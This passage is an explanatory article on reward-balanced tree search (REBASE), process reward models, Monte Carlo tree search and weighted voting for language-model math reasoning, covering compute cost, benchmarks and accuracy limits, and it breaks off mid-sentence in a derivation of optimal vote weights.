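# Reward-balanced tree search and weighted voting in language-model reasoning: accuracy against inference cost

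## What problem do reward-guided search and voting address?

Reward-guided search and voting get more accurate answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes many solutions to one question, a second model, called a reward model, scores them during or after writing, and a simple rule combines them into one answer. Each extra solution takes more computation, so the practical problem is how best to use a fixed amount of computation per question. One approach is reward-balanced search (REBASE), a tree search that gives more continuations to the partial solutions the reward model scores highly. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced REBASE together with a general statement of this allocation problem.

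### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the question and the solution so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

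Two sampled solutions to the same question will therefore usually differ, and small differences grow because each token feeds into the prediction of the next. In an example problem from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. One sampled solution might count the all-yellow pair, add the six mixed pairs and reach the correct answer of 7. Another might begin by listing the colours, miss the all-yellow pair and answer 6.

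The policy model is the model that writes the solutions. A prefix is the question plus the steps written so far. All the prefixes the model could produce form a tree with the question at its root, and each finished solution is a path from the root to a leaf.

### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest way to spend more computation is repeated sampling: draw complete solutions independently from the policy model. How often this turns up something correct is measured by pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n solutions is correct. The usual estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For each problem one draws a pool of m solutions, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random subset of n contains at least one of them:

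$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \binom{m-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

If three of a problem's ten solutions are correct, the chance that two picked at random are both wrong is 7/10 × 6/9, or 0.47, so pass@2 for that problem is 0.53. The overall score is the average over problems.

A high pass@n does not give a user the right answer, because computing pass@n requires already knowing that answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH dataset. Between 100 and 10,000 solutions, pass@n rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from any practical selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the gap, because the check covers only the final answer and 10,000 tries at a short answer will include some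 chance hits. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one try, reached 57% with 10,000 tries. Even with a generous allowance for guessing, most of the correct solutions in these collections went unused.

Majority voting needs no second model. It chooses the most common final answer, whatever reasoning led there. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method on the hypothesis that correct solutions tend to agree while wrong ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The correct answer does not need an absolute majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers at 7% each, the right answer wins once the sample is large enough. But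 if a single wrong answer appears 35% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

Best-of-n uses a reward model to score n solutions and returns the answer of the highest-scoring one, so a rare correct solution can win if it gets the highest score. Weighted voting combines this scoring with majority voting. Each solution counts as a vote for its answer, usually weighted by its reward score.

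### Reward models and their training

An outcome reward model scores only finished solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a model to predict the label. They then used it to pick the best of 100 solutions to each test problem, which helped about as much as making the policy model 30 times larger. These labels are easy to produce, but they reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and they don't show where a wrong solution went wrong.

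A process reward model (PRM) scores a partial solution after each step, so a search can use the score to choose what to explore next. The training data is difficult to produce because a person or program has to judge every intermediate step, while a final answer can be checked automatically.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers usually stopped at the first error, and they produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Best-of-n selection with the resulting process reward model (PRM) solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, more than selection with an outcome reward model or majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different data, which makes that comparison harder to interpret, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds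 on identical solutions.

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a procedure:

1. Take a solution to a problem with a known answer, and cut it off after some step.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution from that point eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known one.
4. Label the step. Under "hard" estimation the label is 1 if any of the eight is correct and 0 otherwise; under "soft" estimation it is the fraction that are correct.

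If three of the eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, mainly because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline. Their dataset covered roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems, and Wu and colleagues used it to train the reward model for REBASE.

Such a label measures whether a particular completer could still reach the right answer from that step, which is close to measuring whether the step is correct but not the same. A faulty step gets a 1 if one continuation in eight repairs the error or reaches the answer by chance, and a sound step in a very hard problem gets a 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the job. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes more recent work that seeks a more reliable basis by training step-level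 verifiers with formal verification tools, which are software that checks logic mechanically.

### Searching over partial solutions

Repeated sampling generates a whole solution even when the first line is wrong. A search guided by a process reward model (PRM) can abandon such a solution early and use the computation elsewhere.

Beam search extends every prefix it holds by one step, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the best. With a width of four, it drops the fifth-best prefix in each round, even if that prefix scored almost as well as the fourth.

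Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeatedly moves down the tree from the question, choosing prefixes that have a high estimated value or few visits, and expands the prefix it reaches. It then evaluates the new prefixes and updates the estimates and visit counts along the path, which changes where the next descent goes.

Reward-guided search and voting belong to a larger group of methods called test-time scaling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into lengthening a single line of reasoning, sampling finished solutions and combining them, and searching over unfinished solutions. Many practical systems mix these approaches, most commonly by searching over unfinished solutions and then selecting from the finished ones by voting or another method.

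### Counting the cost

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard approximation. To process one token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{generated tokens}$$

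A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 3.9 × 10¹² FLOPs (2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 280) to write a 280-token solution. That matches the figure Wu and colleagues report for one solution to a MATH problem by Llemma-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The 34-billion-parameter version needs 19.0 × 10¹² FLOPs per solution, nearly as many as five solutions from the smaller model.

The approximation leaves out a term for attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context length × model width per token. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which are common dimensions, the term is about 73 million operations at the 280th token, against 14 billion for the main term. At the 30,000th token it would be nearly 8 billion, and the approximation would be much too low. FLOPs are also a poor measure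 of waiting time or monetary cost. Brown and colleagues call them a crude measure, partly because hardware can process many independent samples together more efficiently than one at a time.

With a cost and an accuracy for each configuration, one can compare them. A configuration is dominated if another is at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that nothing dominates. The accuracies in this table are invented:

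| Configuration | Cost per question (10¹² FLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: small model, 1 solution | 4 | 30% |
| B: large model, 1 solution | 19 | 34% |
| C: small model, 8 solutions and a vote | 31 | 39% |
| D: large model, 3 solutions and a vote | 57 | 37% |

C dominates D because it uses less compute and scores higher. A, B and C form the frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much compute is available. A frontier covers only the configurations that have been tested, so calling a method "Pareto-optimal" means that no alternative in that experiment dominated it.

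Wu and colleagues state the general problem as a minimisation. Let N be the number of parameters in the policy model, T the number of tokens it generates, S the inference strategy (greedy decoding, majority voting, a tree search and so on) and E the error rate. For a budget of C FLOPs, find

$$(N_{\text{opt}}(C),\, T_{\text{opt}}(C);\, S) = \underset{(N,\,T,\,S)\ \text{s.t.}\ \text{FLOPs}(N,\,T,\,S)\,=\,C}{\arg\min}\ E(N, T; S)$$

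At a budget of 19 × 10¹² FLOPs, for instance, the options include generating one solution with the 34-billion-parameter model and generating just under five with the 7-billion-parameter model, then combining them by some rule. Researchers have no theory that predicts E, so they have to measure it for each model and strategy at a range of budgets and see which curve is lowest at each budget.

### What the benchmarks test

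Most of the measurements use three sets of mathematics problems with short final answers that a program can check.

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifier, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. On a sample of 20 problems, a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and a student who disliked mathematics got 8. Lightman and colleagues randomly picked 500 of the 5,000 test problems to form MATH500 and moved the other 4,500 into their training data.

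AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam for students who did well in earlier rounds. According to the Mathematical Association of America, it has 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. The two exams given each year make a benchmark of 30 problems, and using a new edition lowers the risk that a model has seen them in training. AIME is much harder than GSM8K. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five other small models scored 0.0% on both the 2024 and the 2025 editions. Voting and scoring can't help on a problem for which the policy model never writes a correct solution.

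The size of the test set matters when two methods have similar scores. If we treat the problems as a random sample, an accuracy of 45% on MATH500 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, though comparing two methods on the same problems removes some of that noise. An accuracy of 50% on 30 AIME problems has a standard error of about nine points, and each problem is worth 3.3 points.

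## How does reward-balanced search build its tree?

Reward-balanced search (REBASE) generates many solutions in parallel, one step at a time. After each step, a process reward model (PRM) scores the partial solutions. Those with the highest scores get several continuations and those with the lowest get none, while the total number of continuations stays close to a number the user sets at the start.

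### The procedure

The user chooses a solution budget N and a balance temperature $T_b$, which sets how strongly the continuations concentrate on high-scored prefixes. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the search then runs like this:

1. Sample N first steps from the policy model. They form depth 1 of the tree. Set the remaining budget $B_0$ to N.
2. Score every prefix at the current depth i with the PRM. The reward $R_j$ of prefix j is the PRM's output at the end of its latest step, given the question and all the earlier steps.
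3. Count the solutions that finished at this depth, $C_i$, and subtract them: $B_i = B_{i-1} - C_i$. If the budget is now zero, stop.
4. Work out how many children each prefix j gets:

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B_i\,\frac{\exp(R_j/T_b)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T_b)}\right)$$

5. Sample that many next steps for each prefix, move down one depth and return to step 2.

The fraction in the formula is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Before rounding, the ratio between two prefixes' shares is $\exp((R_a - R_b)/T_b)$, so it depends only on the gap between their scores. Wu and colleagues set $T_b$ to 0.1 in their experiments. At that setting, a prefix that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as many continuations, and one that scores 0.3 higher gets about 20 times as many.

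The balance temperature is separate from the policy model's sampling temperature, and REBASE needs both. The policy model generates all the children of a prefix from the same text, so they differ only because of random sampling. With a sampling temperature near zero, they would all be the same step. Wu and colleagues kept the sampling temperature at 1.0.

In pseudocode:

```
input: question x, solution budget N, balance temperature T

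prefixes = N first steps sampled from the policy model
B = N
finished = empty list

loop:
    score every prefix with the PRM
    move completed solutions from prefixes to finished
    B = B - (number of solutions just moved)
    if B <= 0, or prefixes is empty, or depth limit reached:
        return finished
    Z = sum over prefixes k of exp(R_k / T)
    next = empty list
    for each prefix j:
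        W = round(B * exp(R_j / T) / Z)
        add to next: prefix j extended by W separately sampled steps
    prefixes = next
```

This version is stricter than the published description in a few places. It leaves finished solutions out of the sum, because they cannot have children and would otherwise use part of the budget. It stops when the budget is zero or below, whereas the original stops only at exactly zero. The depth limit comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which restates REBASE with a maximum tree depth as a second way for the search to end. Without some limit, the loop would keep running if the model never wrote a final answer.

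### One round with eight prefixes

Suppose N is 8 and the PRM gives the eight first steps scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. None of these steps is a complete solution, so the full budget of 8 is available. The table shows the resulting widths at four balance temperatures. It also gives the unrounded values for $T_b$ = 0.1.

| PRM score | Width at 0.02 | Unrounded at 0.1 | Width at 0.1 | Width at 0.2 | Width at 1 |
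|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 4.12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.52 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.52 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

At $T_b$ = 0.1, the top prefix gets four children, the next two get two each, the fourth gets one, and the bottom four get none, so the search drops them permanently.

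The tree now has nine prefixes at depth 2. Suppose the problem is short and three of them are complete solutions. The budget falls to 8 − 3 = 5, and the search divides five continuations among the other six prefixes. If their scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the widths are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all five new prefixes reach an answer at depth 3, the budget falls to zero and the search returns 3 + 5 = 8 finished solutions.

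The policy model wrote 8 + 9 + 5 = 22 steps. Eight independent solutions of the same lengths, three with two steps and five with three, would have taken 21. By design, the search produces roughly as much text as repeated sampling but distributes it differently. The first version of Wu, Sun and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Inference for Problem-Solving with Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's efficiency to limiting the total width of the tree at each depth.

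### What rounding does to the total

The rounded widths at $T_b$ = 0.1 add up to 9, which is over the budget of 8. Rounding can also leave the total under budget. With three prefixes at 0.8 and five at 0.5, the unrounded widths are 2.46 for each of the three and 0.12 for each of the five. These round to 2 and 0, for a total of 6.

These errors do not accumulate across depths, because each round's budget is N minus the number of finished solutions, regardless of how many prefixes exist. After the round that produced only six prefixes, the next round would again divide 8. N is still only a target, and the final count can miss it. If nine prefixes all finish together, the search returns nine solutions and the remaining budget is −1, so testing for exactly zero is unsafe. If six finish together, a budget of 2 remains but there are no prefixes left to expand.

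Wu and colleagues do not explain, in the paper or in the README of their public code, how the search keeps the number of children within its budget. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which builds a more memory-efficient tree search on that code, provides some evidence. It gives the same formula with a ceiling in place of ordinary rounding, so every fraction goes up to the next whole number. Every prefix, however bad, then gets at least one child, and the worked round gives 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 14. With the ceiling alone at every depth, the number of unfinished branches would shrink only when solutions finished, and the tree could grow far past its budget. A working program therefore needs a further rule. It could assign children to the prefixes in order of score until the budget runs out, which here would give 5, 2 and 1. Or it could round everything down and assign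 the leftover children to the prefixes with the largest fractions, which would give 4, 2, 1 and 1, with a random choice between the two prefixes tied at 0.8.

Rounding still matters when N is large, because the number of prefixes also grows with N and the average width stays near one, where rounding has the most effect. For any even number of prefixes, if half score 0.10 higher than the other half and $T_b$ = 0.1, the unrounded widths are 1.46 and 0.54. Both round to 1, so the search behaves as if the scores were equal. If the gap widens to 0.12, the widths are 1.54 and 0.46, which round to 2 and 0, and the search drops the lower-scoring half. The softmax is smooth, but ordinary rounding makes the allocation jump, so a small change in the scores can determine whether the search keeps half of its prefixes.

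### The two limits of the balance temperature

As $T_b$ rises, the softmax shares even out until every prefix gets one child. In the worked round, this already happens at $T_b$ = 1, where the unrounded widths range from 0.65 to 1.31 and all round to 1. Each solution then continues to the end without branching, so REBASE becomes repeated sampling and the PRM's scores no longer affect how the tree grows. This is typical at $T_b$ = 1 but not guaranteed, since one prefix scoring 1 among seven scoring 0 would still get two children.

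As $T_b$ falls towards zero, the best prefix gets the whole budget. In the example, the prefix with 0.9 gets all eight children once $T_b$ is below about 0.03. The search is then greedy. It writes eight candidates for the next step, keeps the best, writes eight more from there, and so on. If two prefixes tie for first place, they split the budget equally.

The greedy limit still yields about N finished solutions, but many of them share every step except the last, so a vote among them carries little independent information. Huang and colleagues measured a related effect in a beam search with 20 beams, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Most continuations from the same prefix had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (a measure of closeness in meaning, with a maximum of 1), which is unsurprising for texts that solve the same problem. But prefixes with more similar continuations also tended to lead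 to fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation near −0.5.

Useful settings lie between the limits. The paper's value is 0.1, but Hooper and colleagues report that the open-source code defaults to 0.2, which they used themselves. In the worked round, raising the value from 0.1 to 0.2 moves one continuation from the top prefix to the fifth.

Beam search divides the same budget among only the highest-scored prefixes, which are the top two in the version that Huang and colleagues describe, with eight candidates and four continuations for each survivor. The prefix scored 0.9 gets four children, one of the prefixes scored 0.8 gets four, and the other gets none. A variant called diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the beam into separate subtrees and keeps the best prefix in each. If the four highest-scored prefixes in the example were in one subtree, the prefix scored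 0.6 would get four children as the best in the other, and both prefixes scored 0.8 would get none. REBASE compares all prefixes at a given depth with one another, and its formula gives equal shares to equal scores.

### How it differs from Monte Carlo tree search

In the form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) that Wu and colleagues used as a baseline, each descent from the question moves at every level to the child s with the highest value of

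$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent}(s))}{N(s)}}$$

Here Q(s) is the current estimate of the prefix's quality, and N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it (not the solution budget N). The constant C, set to 1, controls how much the search favours rarely visited prefixes.

MCTS uses visit counts to return to children it has explored less. Suppose a parent has had ten visits. One child has a quality of 0.8 and eight visits, and another has a quality of 0.5 and one visit. Their UCT values are 0.8 + 0.54 = 1.34 and 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the next descent goes to the lower-quality child. REBASE scores each prefix and allocates its width only once. A prefix with a width of zero is never expanded, even if its rivals later score poorly, so the search cannot correct an early mistake by the PRM.

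In exchange, REBASE can do much more of its work in parallel than MCTS. It can expand all the prefixes at one depth together, so a graphics processor can generate their next steps as a batch, and the search takes as many rounds as the longest solution has steps. In MCTS, each descent depends on the updates from the previous one. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (2026) therefore treats REBASE as a breadth-first search, which advances a whole level at a time, and MCTS as a depth-first search, which follows one path and then backtracks.

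Standard MCTS also uses computation to estimate how good a prefix is. In Huang and colleagues' implementation, the policy model generates several complete continuations, called rollouts, from each newly expanded prefix, and a reward model scores them. With four rollouts per expansion, 100 expansions could require 400 completions, generated mainly to estimate values. REBASE replaces the rollouts with a single PRM score per prefix.

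In their appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an MCTS in which the PRM assigns values to new prefixes directly, as in REBASE, without simulating completions. Yet they present the absence of rollouts as a main reason REBASE saves compute, and they suggest that the compute spent on rollouts explains why MCTS did worse than plain sampling in their experiments. If the appendix is accurate, MCTS's weaker results must have another cause, most likely the difference in the order in which MCTS and REBASE expand the tree.

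Their other reason for designing REBASE fits better. They found that MCTS did poorly with weighted voting because it often left many solutions unfinished, and an unfinished solution has no answer to vote for. They don't report how many were unfinished, but their settings show how this can happen. In the smallest configuration, MCTS made 32 expansions, adding four children to the question and two to every other prefix it selected. On a problem that takes eight steps, a search that went straight down four separate branches would use 29 expansions and finish eight solutions, about as many as REBASE would from the same number of expansions. A search that spread its effort evenly would use those 29 expansions to fill the tree only to depth 4, and the last three would add a few prefixes at depth 5, leaving every solution unfinished. Real searches fall somewhere between these cases, and the term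 in the UCT formula that favours rarely visited prefixes pushes them towards the second.

REBASE avoids this because all its surviving branches advance together, and the budget shrinks only when a solution finishes. Except for rounding errors and the length limit, each unit of budget produces one finished solution. The search still abandons prefixes, but it reassigns their share of the budget to others that continue to an answer.

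### What the search needs

REBASE can intervene only between steps, so solutions must be divided into steps. Wu and colleagues rewrote the solutions in MetaMath, a dataset of mathematics problems, in a stepwise format and fine-tuned the policy models on them. They also added an output to the reward model that produces one number at the end of each step. They capped each step at 256 tokens and each solution at 1,024. A policy model without such training needs another rule for where a step ends, such as a line break or a fixed number of tokens.

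The choice matters because the search compares prefixes at the same depth, meaning those with the same number of steps. The first two steps may complete most of the algebra in one solution but only restate the question in another. Both prefixes are at depth 2, so the softmax compares their scores directly. If the PRM tends to give higher scores to prefixes that have not yet attempted anything difficult, the search will allocate more continuations to the second solution and fewer to the first, which is closer to finished.

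A given score must also mean the same thing for every prefix, which is a stronger requirement than ranking the prefixes correctly. The widths depend on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect, but shrinking the gaps can change the widths a great deal. Suppose a second PRM ranks the eight prefixes of the worked round in the same order but compresses its scores into a tenth of the range, from 0.90 down to 0.83. At $T_b$ = 0.1, these scores give the same widths as the original scores at $T_b$ = 1, so each prefix gets one child and no selection takes place. Best-of-n would choose the same solution with either reward model, and beam search would keep the same prefixes.

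A balance temperature is therefore specific to the reward model it was tuned for. It is even less likely to carry over to a different kind of score. Huang and colleagues guide some of their searches with the policy model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it has written. That average is never above zero and has no fixed lower bound, so there is no particular reason to expect a temperature of 0.1 that works for PRM scores between 0 and 1 to work there.

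## How do the finished solutions become one answer?

When REBASE stops, it has produced a set of finished solutions, each with a final answer and a reward score. Weighted voting adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y}{\arg\max} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = y} w_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the final answer of solution i and $w_i$ is the weight of its vote. Wu and colleagues use the reward score as the weight. If every weight is 1, the formula describes majority voting.

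Before adding up votes, a program must group answers by mathematical value, because answers that look different, such as 1/2 and 0.5, may be equal. It also needs a single number for each solution's vote, while a PRM scores every step. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum and the minimum of the step scores as typical choices. Another option is the score after the last step, which the PRM computes from the whole solution.

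### Three rules, three answers

In the marble problem from MATH, the correct number of different pairs is 7. A solution that misses the all-yellow pair gives 6, and one that treats the three yellow marbles as distinguishable gives 15. Suppose six solutions come out like this:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
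| 15 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 6, best-of-n returns 15 and weighted voting returns the correct 7. Without ties, the three rules can return three different answers only if there are at least six solutions. The weighted winner doesn't include the top-scored solution, so it needs at least two votes to outweigh it. The majority winner then needs at least three, and the top-scored solution is the sixth.

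All three rules amount to raising each score to a power and then adding up the results for each answer. A power of 0 gives majority voting, and a power of 1 gives weighted voting. With a very large power, the highest score outweighs all the others, which gives best-of-n. In the example, squaring the scores keeps the answer 7 ahead of 15, by 0.85 to 0.81, but cubing them puts 15 ahead, by 0.73 to 0.56. The choice of rule therefore depends on how far one trusts the reward model over the policy model's vote count.

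*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that any proposed answer could win with the right weights, but no voting rule can be more accurate than pass@n.

### Why more samples stop helping

Let $p_y$ be the probability that a solution from the policy model ends in answer y, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to y. As the number of independent samples n grows, the share of votes for y converges to $p_y$, so majority voting returns the answer with the largest $p_y$. Accuracy on a dataset therefore converges to the share of problems on which the correct answer is the policy model's most probable one (Wu et al., Theorem 1).

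Theorem 2 gives the corresponding limit for weighted voting. The winner is the answer with the largest $p_y \mu_y$, where $\mu_y$ is the average reward score of the solutions that end in y. The policy model and the reward model together determine this limit, and more samples only bring the vote closer to it.

Pass@n has no such limit below 100% if the policy model has some chance of producing the correct answer to every problem. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) states that the correct answer needs only a positive probability for at least one sample to be correct eventually, while voting needs it to be the single most probable answer. This explains why pass@n kept rising in the experiments of Brown and colleagues while voting and other selection methods hardly improved.

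The proof also shows how fast the vote settles. Take the most probable answer and the runner-up, and let d be the gap between their probabilities. Count each sample as +1 if it gives the leader, −1 if it gives the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The average count is d, so the leader's expected margin after n samples is nd votes. The runner-up catches up only if the sum falls at least nd below that expectation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded variables strays from its mean. Each count lies in a range of width 2, so the chance of a shortfall of t is at most $\exp(-2t^2/(4n))$. Setting t = nd gives

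$$P(\text{runner-up catches the leader}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{n d^2}{2}\right)$$

For d = 0.1, the bound reaches 1% at about 920 samples. Other answers could also overtake the leader, so the proof multiplies the bound by the number of possible answers. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, this raises the requirement to about 2,300 samples.

Those sample counts are guaranteed to be enough, but fewer usually suffice. Nguyen and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the probability of a wrong vote, to which each wrong answer k contributes $\exp(-n(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2)$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, this bound hardly differs from Hoeffding's. Reducing the wrong answer's contribution to 1% still takes 919 samples, although by a normal approximation only about 540 are needed. With probabilities of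 0.15 and 0.05, the gap is the same but 172 samples are enough, because most samples go to neither answer and add no noise to the comparison between them.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting settles on the most probable answer as samples are added, even when that answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 35%, the bound of Nguyen and colleagues gives majority voting less than a 1% chance of being right after about 2,400 samples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer.

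Accuracy on a whole dataset can therefore rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the policy model is right 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other four. One sample per question gives an accuracy of 70%, and a vote over three samples gives 72.4%. With unlimited samples, accuracy drops to 60%, because the vote is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. The proof by Wu and colleagues bounds only the size of the difference between accuracy and its limit, so it allows accuracy to approach the limit from above. Their theorem subtracts the error term from the limit, which suggests an approach from below. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *Best-of-Majority* that Chen and colleagues observed such a rise and fall in experiments in 2024.

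Work on combining different models leads to the same kind of limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study true-or-false questions on which voters tend to make mistakes together. If each voter has accuracy α and a shared factor gives their errors a correlation of ρ, the error rate with infinitely many voters is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

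where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to about 17%, while independent errors would give zero. If the shared factor is the difficulty of the question, the formula gives the share of questions that are hard enough to make most votes wrong. That is what Theorem 1 describes for repeated sampling from one model.

The required number of samples depends so much on the gap that a fixed n wastes computation on easy questions. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) chooses n for each question according to how well the answers agree so far. This reduces the number of samples but doesn't raise the limit. If the policy model consistently makes the same mistake, the answers agree early and sampling stops with the wrong answer.

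### When weighting raises the limit

Wu and colleagues informally conclude from their theorems that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than majority voting if the reward model is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher scores on average. This condition is too weak to guarantee the result.

With unlimited samples, weighted voting picks the correct answer c if $p_c\mu_c$ exceeds $p_k\mu_k$ for every wrong answer k, where $p$ is an answer's probability and $\mu$ is its average score. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for normally distributed scores, with an exponential bound on the error. If the correct answer's average score is at least as high as that of each wrong answer, it has the highest total score whenever it has the most votes, so weighting never turns a correct majority vote into a wrong one. Weighting can also correct some wrong majority votes.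 For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and an average score of 0.7, and the leading wrong answer has 0.35 and 0.5, the totals are 0.21 and 0.175, and the correct answer wins.

The ratio of the scores determines how large a minority must be to win. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with two possible answers, in which votes for the correct one count double. The correct answer then needs more than a third of the votes instead of more than half.

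The remark can fail when correct solutions outscore only the pool of all wrong solutions. Consider a question with three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Wrong, plausible | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Wrong, obviously flawed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The average score of all wrong solutions is 0.34/0.60, or 0.57, which is below the correct solutions' 0.6. The reward model is therefore better than random on this question, yet weighted voting gets it wrong even though majority voting gets it right. The obviously flawed solutions lower the average, so it doesn't show how high the plausible mistake scores.

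Such cases must have been outnumbered in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, where weighted voting after repeated sampling beat majority voting for all four policy models they list, by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points on MATH500 and by 1.7 to 5.4 points on GSM8K. A larger comparison by Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, includes exceptions. On MATH500 problems solved by Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority voting reached 61.3%, while weighting by the raw scores of two Llama-based PRMs gave 60.0% and 59.3%. These differences amount to four and six of the 300 test questions, so they are weak evidence that weighting by raw scores does harm, but they do show that it does not reliably help.

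### The best weight for a vote

A reward score is a convenient weight, but nothing so far says it is the right one. Kuang and colleagues derive the weights that make the returned answer most probable, given the solutions and their scores. Their argument starts from a simplified model:

1. The solutions contain m different answers, and none of them is more likely in advance.
2. The policy model is right with probability q, and its errors spread evenly over the other m − 1 answers.
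3. A correct solution receives score s with probability density $f_1(s)$, and a wrong one with density $f_0(s)$.
4. Given the true answer, the solutions and their scores are independent of one another.

Suppose answer a is the true one. Every solution that ends in a is then correct, and contributes a factor of $q f_1(s_i)$ to the probability of the observed set. Every other solution is wrong and contributes $\frac{1-q}{m-1} f_0(s_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Now compare this sum with a baseline that treats all the solutions as wrong. Each vote for a replaces the logarithm of the wrong-solution factor with that of the correct-solution factor. The baseline is the same whichever answer we test, so the most probable answer is the one whose votes have the highest total of

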